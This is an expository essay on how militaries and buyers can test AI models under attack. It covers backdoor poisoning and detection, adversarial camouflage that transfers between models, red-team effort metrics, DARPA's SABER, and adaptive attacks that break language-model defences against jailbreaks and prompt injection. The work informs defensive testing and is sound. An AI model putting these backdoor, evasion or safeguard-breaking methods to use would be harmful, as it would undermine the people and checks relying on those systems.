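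In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that an attacker cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn, if the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The training algorithm must learn the rule from those examples, so a defender who has the model and as many labelled examples can run the same algorithm and learn it too. Kaneko tested two kinds of secret rule on language models. The attacker and the defender both learned the easy kind, and neither did better than chance on the hard kind.

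The result does not cover backdoors planted through the weights or the random numbers. It also requires the defender to have labelled examples of the trigger, which a buyer does not have during the acceptance test. An army might collect them later from pictures of vehicles that its drones flew past.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares them to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see.

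Their introductory example is a program that adds two numbers, with wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, then for y − u, and then for the sum of the two answers. The u cancels out. All three answers are right with a probability of about

0.85³ ≈ 0.61

The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result. After 101 rounds, the chance of a wrong result is about 1%. Even if somebody had deliberately corrupted the answer for x + y, this would do no harm, because the user would almost never ask for x + y directly.

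Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that related methods work for machine-learning models, whatever the supplier did to the model, provided that the correct answers lie close to a known kind of function, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. No such function is known for recognising a tank, and the labels of two random pictures that add up to a picture of a tank don't reveal what it shows. For image classifiers, the method therefore remains an idea for future research.

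A more familiar defence runs the model on many slightly noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. This can help when the model gets a picture wrong but gets most nearly identical pictures right. However, a malicious supplier can corrupt the model's answers for a picture and everything close to it, so that the model gives the same wrong answer for every noisy copy.

### What detectors achieved in TrojAI

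The largest practical attempt to find backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2019, and its organisers built collections of clean and backdoored models for a series of competitions. Research teams wrote detectors that examined a finished model and estimated the probability that it had a backdoor. The organisers kept the test models secret.

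The two dominant approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the network's weights. It is fast but works less well on larger models. Trigger inversion, arguably the more successful approach, searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many inputs. The table shows trigger inversion's best results in several rounds, measured by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

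| Type of model | Date of round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 to February 2021 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Object detection in images | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detection in images | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Detection of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

These scores come from detectors that teams had tuned for the round being scored. When the organisers ran detectors from three of the early image rounds on one another's models, many that had done well in their own round did poorly elsewhere. Detectors can carry over to other rounds, though, since one team's entries for February 2021 still worked on the models from August 2020 and were passable on those from December.

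Some detectors also struggled with weaker backdoors. The language-model round had included only triggers that worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues then tried the four leading detectors, which all had perfect scores, on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. The worst detector fell to roughly the level of guessing, while others did much better. Twelve models is a very small sample, and in a similar experiment with question-answering models the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. Still, a mark that hides four tanks out of five would be quite useful to an enemy, particularly if it also hides the backdoor from the buyer.

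Even a detector with a good score leaves the buyer with an awkward decision. Suppose it flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, and one supplied model in a hundred has a backdoor. Among 1,000 models, it flags 9 of the 10 backdoored ones and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so only 8% of the flagged models have a backdoor. A model that passes still has about a 0.1% chance of having one, which is a useful reduction from 1%. But these figures hold only if the enemy did not try the same detector first and keep only a backdoor that got past it.

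Some false alarms also point to real weaknesses. Reese and colleagues found "natural trojans" in models that nobody had tampered with. These models had learned misleading shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass. An enemy who discovers a shortcut can use it much like a planted trigger, so its origin matters little to the buyer.

Repairing a backdoored model is less certain than detecting one. In one competition on image classifiers, a method that corrects the network's internal signals reduced the triggers' success rate to 7% and kept 96% accuracy on clean pictures. But Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because no current method guarantees it.

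### Evidence about where the model came from

A duty to test for poisoning is hard to meet with test images alone. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force, calls it "intractable to test against all possible triggers". Its main defenses are strict control of access to the data and the model, and monitoring of the system in use. The buyer therefore has to ask how the model was made, and each kind of evidence rules out different ways it could have been poisoned.

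| Evidence | Poisoned training data | Manipulated training run | Weights changed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and records for the data | Rules out unrecorded changes to stored data | No help | No help |
| Digital fingerprint of the approved model file | No help | No help | Rules out changes after approval |
| Proof that training followed the agreed procedure | No help | Rules it out if the proof covers the random numbers | Rules out changes before the proof |
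| Retraining from scratch by the buyer | No help | Rules it out | Rules it out |
| Second model from separate data and a separate supplier, compared in use | Can expose it in one of the models | Can expose it in one of the models | Can expose it in one of the models |

Control of the data is the hardest to achieve on a battlefield. An enemy decides what its own vehicles look like in the pictures that the other side collects, so it can influence the training set without breaking into any computer. Buyers also cannot fully check the history of public datasets and ready-made models. The National Academies think attacks that need unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with the usual protections. This is plausible for a model that the Air Force already guards, but a supplier has full access before delivery, and Reese and colleagues also warn about insiders.

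Retraining from scratch, with the buyer's own code and random numbers, removes whatever the supplier did to the weights. Continuing to train the delivered model is a much weaker defence. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but the standard training method no longer changes it. Retraining from scratch also requires the supplier to hand over the training data. In his slides, Kegelmeyer advises buyers to insist on the training data and full access to the model, and to inspect both, but he warns that "tools are scarce."

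The National Academies suggest that testers plant a simulated backdoor and check whether the monitor detects it. Testers can also use planted backdoors to estimate a detector's success rate. If they draw 29 backdoors at random from a defined family, plant each in a separate model, and the detector finds them all, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that it finds more than 90% of that family. This result puts no bound on the detection rate for a family the testers did not think of.

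Comparing models from separate sources is different because it can expose a backdoor when the trigger appears. In the laboratory, the comparison has the same limitation as any random test, since it cannot reveal the backdoor unless the sample includes a marked tank. In the field, the enemy introduces the marked tank to use the backdoor, and the models can then disagree about it. They will also disagree because of ordinary errors. If each independently misses 1% of vehicles, they will disagree on about 2% of them, and an operator can review those cases.

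If jamming has cut the link to the operator, the software needs a rule for when two models disagree. If the drone reports a target whenever either model does, it will still find tanks marked to trigger a backdoor that hides them, but it will also report buses marked to trigger a backdoor that labels them "military vehicles". If it requires both models to agree, it will ignore the marked buses but miss the marked tanks. A majority vote among three models stops both kinds of backdoor as long as only one model is backdoored and the other two answer correctly.

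## When every copy has the same weakness

Armies often make up for an unreliable weapon by sending several at the same target. If each of three drones has an 80% chance of hitting a tank and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

This is right for a loose connector or a gust of wind, which stops one drone and spares the next. It is wrong for camouflage that defeats the drones' model, because all three carry the same model. Suppose a countermeasure has a 30% chance of defeating every copy and otherwise has no effect. The chance of success is then

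0.7 × 0.992 ≈ 0.69

| Drones sent | Independent failures only | With a 30% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 56% |
| 2 | 96% | 67% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 69.4% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 69.98% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | just under 70% |

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many copies fail at once from a shared cause. Adding more drones cannot raise the result above 70%.

Even a tester who includes the countermeasure can overestimate the success rate of a group of drones. Single drones would succeed in 56% of such trials. If the tester assumed that drones fail independently, the chance that at least one of three succeeds would come out at 91% (1 − 0.44³), but the true figure is still 69%.

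Drones can share ordinary errors too. Two drones running the same model on the same picture make the same mistake, so any independence between their classification errors must come from differences between their pictures.

### Missile defence and the shared term

The argument is oldest in missile defence, where planners fire several interceptors at each incoming warhead. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, wrote the chance of destroying one warhead as

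K = P(track) × [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ]

Here k is the chance that a single interceptor destroys the warhead, and n is the number of interceptors fired at it. P(track) is the chance that the defence completes the steps every shot depends on, which are detecting and tracking the warhead, recognising it as a warhead, and getting the data to the interceptors. If any of these steps fails, all n shots fail.

Suppose the defender wants an 80% chance of stopping all ten warheads. Then K¹⁰ must be at least 0.8, so K must be at least 0.978. If P(track) is below 0.978, the defender can't reach the goal with any number of interceptors, however good they are.

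Decoys create the same trade-off as a drone's detection threshold. A defence that is strict about what counts as a warhead lets some real ones pass, which lowers P(track), while a lenient one has to shoot at decoys. With two convincing decoys per warhead, the defence faces 30 targets for ten warheads, and 100 interceptors allow only about three shots at each target.

A second layer of defence with its own sensors could stop warheads that the first misses. Two layers that each stop 97% of warheads would together stop 99.9%, but only if they hardly ever fail for the same reason. In Wilkening's example of an attack with 100 warheads, shared failures must stay below about 0.1%. By the zero-failure formula, showing this with 95% confidence would take 2,995 trials without a shared failure. Wilkening notes that there are few ways to test, under realistic wartime conditions, the assumption that shared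 failures are rare.

A countermeasure can be accidental. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's badly built Al Hussayn missiles broke up and swerved as they fell. Wilkening estimates that each Patriot interceptor had a 9% to 25% chance of a kill, possibly lower, when the original estimates were far higher.

### What the intercept tests can settle

The United States relies on the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system to stop intercontinental missiles. Its 44 interceptors carry kill vehicles that use infrared sensors to find a warhead in space and then collide with it. A light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead in space because there is no air to slow it down, so an attacker can release balloons that resemble the warhead, or put the warhead inside one.

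The published scores differ a little. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, listed 12 successes in 19 attempts in a record archived in December 2021. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) counts 11 in 20. Part of the disagreement is over a 2006 test in which the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow. The Pentagon's chief tester called it "a hit, but not a kill", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*.

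The physicists object mainly to the test conditions. As of 2021, no GMD flight test had included complex countermeasures. When tests included decoys, they were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use that difference. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. The American Physical Society also notes that the defence would fire four or five interceptors at each object it could not rule out as a warhead. At that rate, 44 interceptors would cover at most 11 objects.

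An agency spokesman defended the record in Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against ‘realistic’ ICBM threats* (2022) by pointing to two tests since 2017 against targets of intercontinental range. Both targets used countermeasures, and the interceptors picked out and destroyed both warheads. Officials have also long argued that outside critics lack classified data and that safety rules limit how realistic a test can be. According to NewsNation's *Pentagon slams Netflix’s ‘A House of Dynamite’ over defense missile portrayal*, the agency said in 2025 that the critics' figure of about 50% was based on earlier prototypes, and that current interceptors had shown "a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade."

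The point about prototypes is fair, because a score that pools 25 years of tests mixes several versions of the interceptor, and a random-sample bound applies only to the version tested. But the perfect decade consists of only four tests. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* lists four successful GMD tests from June 2014 to December 2023, just after the last failure in July 2013. Even if the four were independent trials of one design, they would show only that its reliability is above 47% with 95% confidence, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. At the same confidence level, the two tests with countermeasures would show only that it is above 22% against the countermeasures used.

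The causes of the failures matter more than the score. *Ground-based Interceptor Development*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes most of them to inconsistent manufacturing and test anomalies and finds no fundamental flaw in the idea of destroying a warhead by collision. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's list supports this. In three of the eight failures the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster, and in others the software, a silo arm or the sensor's cooling failed. The list attributes none of them to a decoy. Defenders can reasonably take this as good news about the interceptor, because engineers can fix such faults. But because the failures were of this kind, the record contains very little information about P(track) against an enemy with good decoys.

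The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, can see the classified data, so its view carries particular weight. Its report for the 2025 fiscal year, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, credits GMD with a demonstrated capability against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. It also finds that the flight tests, ground tests and simulations have covered too little variety in realistic countermeasures, electronic attack and attack size. Both sides can accept the first finding, but the second leaves the dispute about better decoys open. In *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, a reply to the agency, Grego (2025), a co-author of the physicists' study, says that any talk of effectiveness has to specify what the system is effective against.

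Wilkening was less pessimistic than the physicists about the contest itself. The United States has far more money and expertise than a country like North Korea, and red teams could help it prepare for countermeasures. Even Britain and the United States took years to develop countermeasures against the fairly simple radars around Moscow.

### Preparing against a stand-in

An enemy can find a weakness in the drone's model without having a copy of it. An input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task on similar data, an effect researchers call transfer. The enemy can therefore train or download a similar model, develop camouflage that fools it, and use that camouflage against the real drone.

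To test transfer, Liu and colleagues optimised the model-car camouflage described earlier against four detectors, then tried it on others they had not used to design it. The table gives its success rates by group of detectors.

| Detectors | Simulator | 1:18 scale model |
|---|---|---|
| The four used in the design | 77% | 66% |
| Unseen convolutional networks | 82% | 73% |
| Unseen vision transformers | 80% | 71% |

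The pattern worked slightly better on the unseen detectors than on the four it was made for. A likely reason is that Liu and colleagues had chosen those four to be as different from one another as possible, which may have made them harder to fool with a single pattern.

To choose them, the team calculated how the picture would have to change to lower each detector's score. This direction is the gradient, g, and the similarity of two models A and B is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

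S(A, B) = (g_A · g_B) / (|g_A| |g_B|)

A value of 1 means the same small change hurts both models most. A value near 0 means their most damaging changes are unrelated, and a negative value means a change that hurts one model tends to help the other.

Patterns designed on a single detector worked poorly against very different networks, as did a pattern designed on two detectors from the same family. Adding a third detector and then a fourth helped each time, but a fifth added little because the others already covered most of its weaknesses. An enemy may therefore need only a few well-chosen detectors to stand in for the one it is attacking.

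Transfer can be weaker than this. The original attacker of KataGo won only a few percent of its games against two other Go programs. The camouflage figures come from public detectors trained to recognise ordinary cars, and a military model trained on secret pictures may share fewer weaknesses with the models an enemy can download. Nobody has published a transfer rate for a fielded weapon.

### How much a second model helps

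The obvious remedy is to use different models. If half of the drones carry model A and half carry model B, a countermeasure has to defeat both models to stop the whole group. Suppose it has a 30% chance of defeating each. The highest possible chance that at least one drone succeeds, however many are sent, then depends on how often a countermeasure that defeats A also defeats B.

| Chance that B is defeated too | Chance that both are defeated | Ceiling on success |
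|---|---|---|
| 100% (same model) | 30% | 70% |
| 80% | 24% | 76% |
| 30% (independent) | 9% | 91% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |

At a transfer rate of 80%, about what Liu and colleagues measured per picture in the simulator, the benefit of a second model would be only six percentage points. Buying from two suppliers is not enough if both start from the same public network or the same training pictures. The type of network is also a poor guide to whether a pattern will transfer. In the same study, a pattern designed on a vision transformer transferred better to convolutional networks than one designed on a convolutional network, because that transformer's gradients happened to be closer to theirs.

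Separate teams can make similar errors even when no enemy is involved. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote versions of a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. On a million random tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a mathematical reason the year before. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly developed version fails on input x. The chance that two versions developed separately both fail on a random input is

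average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ(x)

where p is the average failure rate. Independence would give only p². The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. If 5% of pictures are hard and each model misses a fifth of those and nothing else, p is 1%. Both models then miss 0.2% of pictures, 20 times as many as independence predicts. An enemy who makes every picture hard drives the joint failure rate up further.

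An attack designed for one model is less likely to defeat a model that does a different task. Liu and colleagues also tested their camouflage on segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing a box around an object. The scores below are out of 100. The detector's score is average precision, and the segmentation models' score measures how well the marked area overlaps with the real car.

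| Model under attack | Plain car | Pattern designed on two detectors | Pattern designed on a detector and KNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN (detector) | 90 | 22 | 29 |
| KNet (segmentation) | 84 | 71 | 38 |
| SAN (segmentation) | 84 | 80 | 63 |
| MaskFormer (segmentation) | 85 | 55 | 27 |

A drone that checked its detector against KNet or SAN would have kept most of its ability to see the car under the first pattern. Adding one segmentation model to the attack's design also made the other two perform worse, although neither was used in the design. The detector's performance fell almost as much as before.

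Systems that rely on different physics give firmer protection against a shared weakness than systems that only run different software. Paint that fools a colour camera doesn't hide an engine's heat, so the crew also needs a way to hide from a thermal camera. In missile defence, the Navy's Aegis interceptors strike in space, as GMD's do, so the American Physical Society considers them open to the same countermeasures. A defence that waits until the warhead is back in the atmosphere has an advantage because the air strips away light decoys, though only in about the last ten seconds. Even sensors that use different physics can fail together if the enemy feeds them matching false data, as in the spoofing of cameras and lidars.

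### Checking whether failures are independent

The simplest way to check whether identical weapons fail independently is to fire again against the same countermeasure after a miss. If failures are independent, the second shot succeeds as often as the first. In the opening example, the first drone succeeds 56% of the time, but the next succeeds only 25% of the time after one miss and 7% after two, because each miss makes it more likely that the countermeasure has defeated the model they all share. GMD has had only one test with two interceptors, so nobody can estimate this drop from its flight record.

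For two different models, the tester runs both on the same encounters and counts how often both fail. Suppose that in 200 encounters with camouflaged vehicles, model A misses 120 and model B misses 80. Independence predicts about

200 × (120/200) × (80/200) = 48

encounters in which both miss. If the tester counts 75, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the buyer should use 75 in 200 as the joint failure rate instead of multiplying the separate ones.

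Testing on natural images takes a much bigger sample, because joint failures are rare. If two models each miss 1% of vehicles and their errors are independent, both will miss one vehicle in 10,000. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 pictures without a joint miss. With 299 pictures and no joint miss, the joint miss rate could only be bounded at 1%, which is no better than the rate for one model alone. Neither result would carry over to a contested environment, since two models with unrelated errors on natural images can still be fooled by the same paint.

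The attack in the test also has to target both models at once, because an enemy who knows that the drones carry two models will design against both. In 2017, Warren He and colleagues combined several weak defences for image classifiers, including some designed to complement one another. An attacker who knew about all of them could still fool the combination with small changes to the picture. Another team later trained the members of an ensemble to make different errors, and its tests suggested that this made attacks much harder. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated the same ensemble almost completely with a more thorough attack. Both attacks changed pixels directly, with full knowledge of the models, so they overstate what a crew with paint could do. But a tester who designs camouflage against model A and finds that model B still detects the tank has measured only whether the camouflage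 transfers from A to B.

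## Red-team results and measures of attacker effort

How often a red team defeats a weapon depends on how hard the team tries. A team that spends an afternoon painting a tank to fool a drone learns far less about the drone than one that works for six months with a copy of its model. To interpret either result, a buyer needs a measure of attacker effort, meaning the time, money, skill, access and number of attempts the team used in trying to make the weapon fail.

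### Effort in place of time

Engineers often state a machine's reliability as the chance that it runs for a given time without failing. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed a similar measure of security that replaces time with the attacker's effort, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. The official ratings of the day graded a computer system by the safeguards its designers had built in and did not measure how well it would resist an attack.

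Let E be the effort an attacker spends before the next breach. E is a random variable, and its distribution is the effort-to-breach distribution. The probability that the system resists an attack of effort e is

R(e) = P(E > e)

(This R(e) is a function of effort, unlike the reliability R in the acceptance test.) The mean effort to next breach is the area under the curve of R(e):

mean effort = ∫ R(e) de, from zero to infinity

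In the simplest case, each extra day of effort has the same chance of success, and the probability that the system resists an attack of e days is R(e) = exp(−e/m), where m is the mean effort needed to succeed. If m is 50 days, the system has an 82% chance of resisting a 10-day attack and a 14% chance of resisting a 100-day attack. About 63% of attackers would succeed within 50 days, so a mean of 50 days does not make the system safe for that long.

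Littlewood and colleagues separated how a system responds to a given amount of attacker effort from how much effort attackers will actually make. Estimates of the failure rate in the field should similarly separate q, the failure rate under countermeasures, from a, the share of encounters in which the enemy uses them. A red team can help measure q, but it cannot tell the buyer how determined the enemy will be.

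They called their own proposal tentative and raised several doubts about it:

- Effort has many components, and there is no exchange rate between an expert's week and a month of computing. A bribe takes hardly any time at all.
- Attackers can learn off-line, by studying documents or practising on another system, and the owner never sees this effort. Failed attempts can also be valuable. Someone who has ruled out 900 of 1,000 possible passwords could sell that knowledge to the next attacker.
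- Deliberately inserted faults do not fit the scheme. With a backdoor, the attacker spends the effort before the system enters service, and setting it off later costs almost nothing.
- The chance of success per day may change during an attack. It falls if attackers try their best ideas first and rises if they learn from their failures.
- R(e) may never reach zero, because some systems might withstand unlimited effort. The mean effort is then infinite.

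### Thirteen students against a computer network

Littlewood and colleagues suggested collecting data by having "tame" attackers try to breach a real system. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, did this at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They invited final-year computer engineering students to attack a network of 22 workstations that other people were using for normal work. Thirteen students took part over seven weeks and submitted 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports.

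The attacks were easy. All nine students who tried the most common method took control of a workstation, and seven of them then took control of the central server. The network's administrator hardly noticed the attacks, which suggests that a lack of reported breaches is poor evidence of security.

Measuring effort was much harder. Some students counted only their time at a keyboard and left out planning. Others ran programs on many machines at once, and the researchers had no obvious way to add computing time to working time. The students also disagreed about what counted as a breach, so one might file a single report for steps that another split into two. Olovsson and colleagues found no single measure of effort, and they warn that the totals of 37 and 25 mean little in themselves.

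*On the modelling of preventive security based on a PC network intrusion* (Gustafson, Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996) describes a further experiment, in which undergraduates attacked a network of personal computers. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data of this kind to propose that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeed, and a breach is mostly luck. In the standard phase, they use known methods and succeed much more often. In the third phase, they have run out of known methods and have to invent new ones, and their success rate drops again.

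During the standard phase, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution, as they would if the chance of success per day were constant. Methods from reliability engineering may therefore work for that phase. The hypothesis rests on students attacking ordinary computers. If it also holds for weapons, a red team that defeats the drone several times in the first weeks and then stops finding anything may have run out of known tricks while the drone still has plenty of weaknesses.

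### DARPA's SABER programme

Military AI has even less data of this kind. The operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", according to *SABER*, DARPA's web page for the red-team programme mentioned earlier. One reason is that most demonstrated attacks took place in laboratories (DARPA, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, 2025).

In slides for potential bidders, SABER's programme manager stated the programme's hypothesis that a red team with the latest physical, AI, cyber and electronic-warfare techniques can assess AI-enabled battlefield systems more effectively than a team without them (Bastian, 2025). The hypothesis is about how well red teams assess systems, so it could be true even if every system they attacked turned out to be robust.

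DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), sets the rules. The red team starts without passwords, model weights or pre-installed backdoors. It may attack anything that affects the AI, including the surroundings, the sensors, the training data and the model itself. It may not bypass the AI, for instance by taking over a vehicle's steering. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the rest of the system (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*).

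DARPA also told bidders that the red team will get some general information about its targets. The exercises will compare several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to none. That comparison could be useful to buyers because it would show how much an enemy gains by capturing a drone and extracting its model.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System under attack | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous drone with rotors |
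| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, lidar, radar | Cameras, perhaps thermal imaging |
| Red team's goal | Reduce the vehicle's average speed on the way to its destination | Reduce the success rate of reconnaissance or strike missions |
| Months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing techniques, to establish a baseline. In the other three, it also uses tools that the programme's contractors have developed.

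#### The effectiveness metric

DARPA scores the red team with a metric called AI Red Team Effectiveness:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled between zero and one. The weights θ add to one and reflect the importance of each term in the exercise. A higher score means a more effective red team, and DARPA wants the score to rise 10% above the baseline by month three, 20% by month six and 40% by month nine.

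The same increase can describe very different results. Suppose that the weights are equal, and that the first attack leaves the vehicle with 80% of its normal speed and uses half of the maximum time and cost. The score is

1 / [(0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3] ≈ 1.67

A 40% increase raises it to 2.33. The red team can reach that value with the same time and cost by slowing the vehicle to 29% of its normal speed. It can also reach it by keeping the vehicle at 80% of normal speed and cutting the time and cost from 50% to 24% of the maximum. The first improvement reveals a much more serious weakness, while the second makes a minor one quicker and cheaper to exploit.

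With equal weights, doing nothing scores even better. It takes no time and no money, so only P = 1 remains, and the score is 3. In this example, the original attack beats doing nothing only if performance has a weight above 71%. DARPA can avoid the problem by choosing suitable weights, and it intends the metric to reveal a range of trade-offs instead of a single best attack. A buyer should still ask for P, T and C separately. (Bastian's slides call 1/ARTE a proxy for operational security risk, but by this definition 1/ARTE falls as attacks become cheaper and more damaging, so a low value would mean a high risk.)

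#### What 2026 has brought

The public news from 2026 is about contracts. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to the defence company BAE Systems. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. Neither gives any exercise results. If the 24-month schedule began with these awards, the second exercise will end in late 2027 or early 2028. Even then, outsiders may see only part of the results, because much of the work is secret and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

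### What a success and a failure each prove

If a red team hides a tank from the drone with a net, the drone has a weakness, no matter how many ordinary tests it has passed. One success does not show how often the net would work, but testers can estimate that by repeating the same trick in a random sample of encounters, as they can with any fixed countermeasure.

If the team finds nothing, the result applies only to what that team could do with its access and budget. The zero-failure formula, with each team counted as one trial, shows how little one such result proves. If 29 teams drawn at random from a population of similar teams all fail to beat the drone, the buyer has 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of teams in that population would succeed. After only one failed team, the upper bound on that share is 95%, because even if 95% of similar teams could beat the drone, one in twenty would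 still fail.

Even 299 attempts by the one team hardly help, because the same people may overlook the same idea each time. The enemy may also be more skilled than any team in the population, or have better access. Only a mathematical proof can rule out every attack, and only for the inputs it covers.

### Two systems whose curves cross

As with jamming, a curve tells a buyer more than a single percentage. This one shows the attackers' success rate against their effort, measured in attempts, working days or money. Here are two invented drones under attack by teams of equal size. Drone A has many small weaknesses, which teams find at a steady rate. Drone B has one glaring weakness that 30% of teams think of within days, and nothing else that a team could find. The chance that a team has succeeded after e working days is

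A: 1 − exp(−e/50)

B: 0.3 × [1 − exp(−e/2)]

| Working days by one team | Teams that defeat A | Teams that defeat B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 12% |
| 5 | 10% | 28% |
| 10 | 18% | 30% |
| 20 | 33% | 30% |
| 50 | 63% | 30% |
| 100 | 86% | 30% |

The curves for drones A and B cross at about 18 days. A buyer who gives red teams a week will conclude that drone A is harder to defeat, while one who gives them two months will conclude that drone B is. Each conclusion is correct for attackers who have that much time. Drone A is the better choice against crews who improvise at the front, and drone B is the better choice against a single well-funded laboratory.

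The mean effort would not show any of this. It is 50 days for A and infinite for B, because 70% of teams never defeat B. Yet far more teams defeat B than A in the first week.

Dividing the work among several teams changes the picture again. Littlewood and colleagues asked whether many small attacks are equivalent to one large one. For A they are. Ten teams that work separately for five days have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, the same as one team working for 50 days. For B, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is about

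1 − 0.725¹⁰ ≈ 96%

compared with 30% for the single team. This assumes that the teams' ideas are independent. If they all trained at the same school, the advantage would be smaller. For a weapon like B, a buyer with money for 50 days of red-teaming would learn more from ten different teams than from one.

The curve should also separate the effort of finding a weakness from the effort of using it again. An enemy that spends 100 days developing a paint scheme and puts it on 1,000 tanks has spent a tenth of a day of research per tank. Each further success requires only the paint and the time to apply it. ARTE adds the two kinds of effort together, because T and C cover both preparing an attack and delivering it.

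### Defences that had faced only old attacks

A curve will make a system look too strong if the attackers did not adapt to the system. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences for language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The defences aim to stop users from obtaining harmful answers, or to stop outsiders from hiding instructions in text that the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but their tests had typically used fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks not tailored to the defence.

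Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of the 12 defences, and the success rate rose above 90% for most of them. Their programs proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt, a method that was not fundamentally new. One defence used a model trained on examples of earlier attacks. Only 2% of attacks in a standard test got past it, but the adapted attack succeeded 96% of the time.

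The results also show how much an attacker can gain from knowing how a defence works. One defence ran the model a second time with a different task and looked for suspicious similarities between the two runs. The attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker did not know about this check and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Secrecy helped a little, but a buyer who relied on it would still have had a very weak defence.

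More than 500 people took part in a competition that Nasr and colleagues organised. Together they broke every case in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69%. The comparison favours the participants because it sets the combined ideas of many people against one program. Still, a buyer who had used only the automated search would have missed weaknesses in almost a third of those cases.

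The experiment gives no effort-to-breach curve. Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much effort an attack would take. A defence that failed in their tests may still stop less determined attackers, as they acknowledge for filters that screen a model's inputs. Language models are also easier to attack in one respect, because an attacker can choose every word of a text, which is more control than a tank crew has over the pixels of a picture. But the defences of Go programs and person detectors failed in the same way.

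### How an effort figure ages

Even a careful estimate of attacker effort can become outdated without any change to the system. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard. Cryptographers attack proposed schemes in public and grow more confident in a scheme with each attack it survives. HAWK had survived two years of these attacks.

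Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a serious attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on organising the work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

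HAWK was not yet in use, so the attack harmed nobody. Longer keys would have made the scheme too inefficient to compete, and its designers withdrew it.

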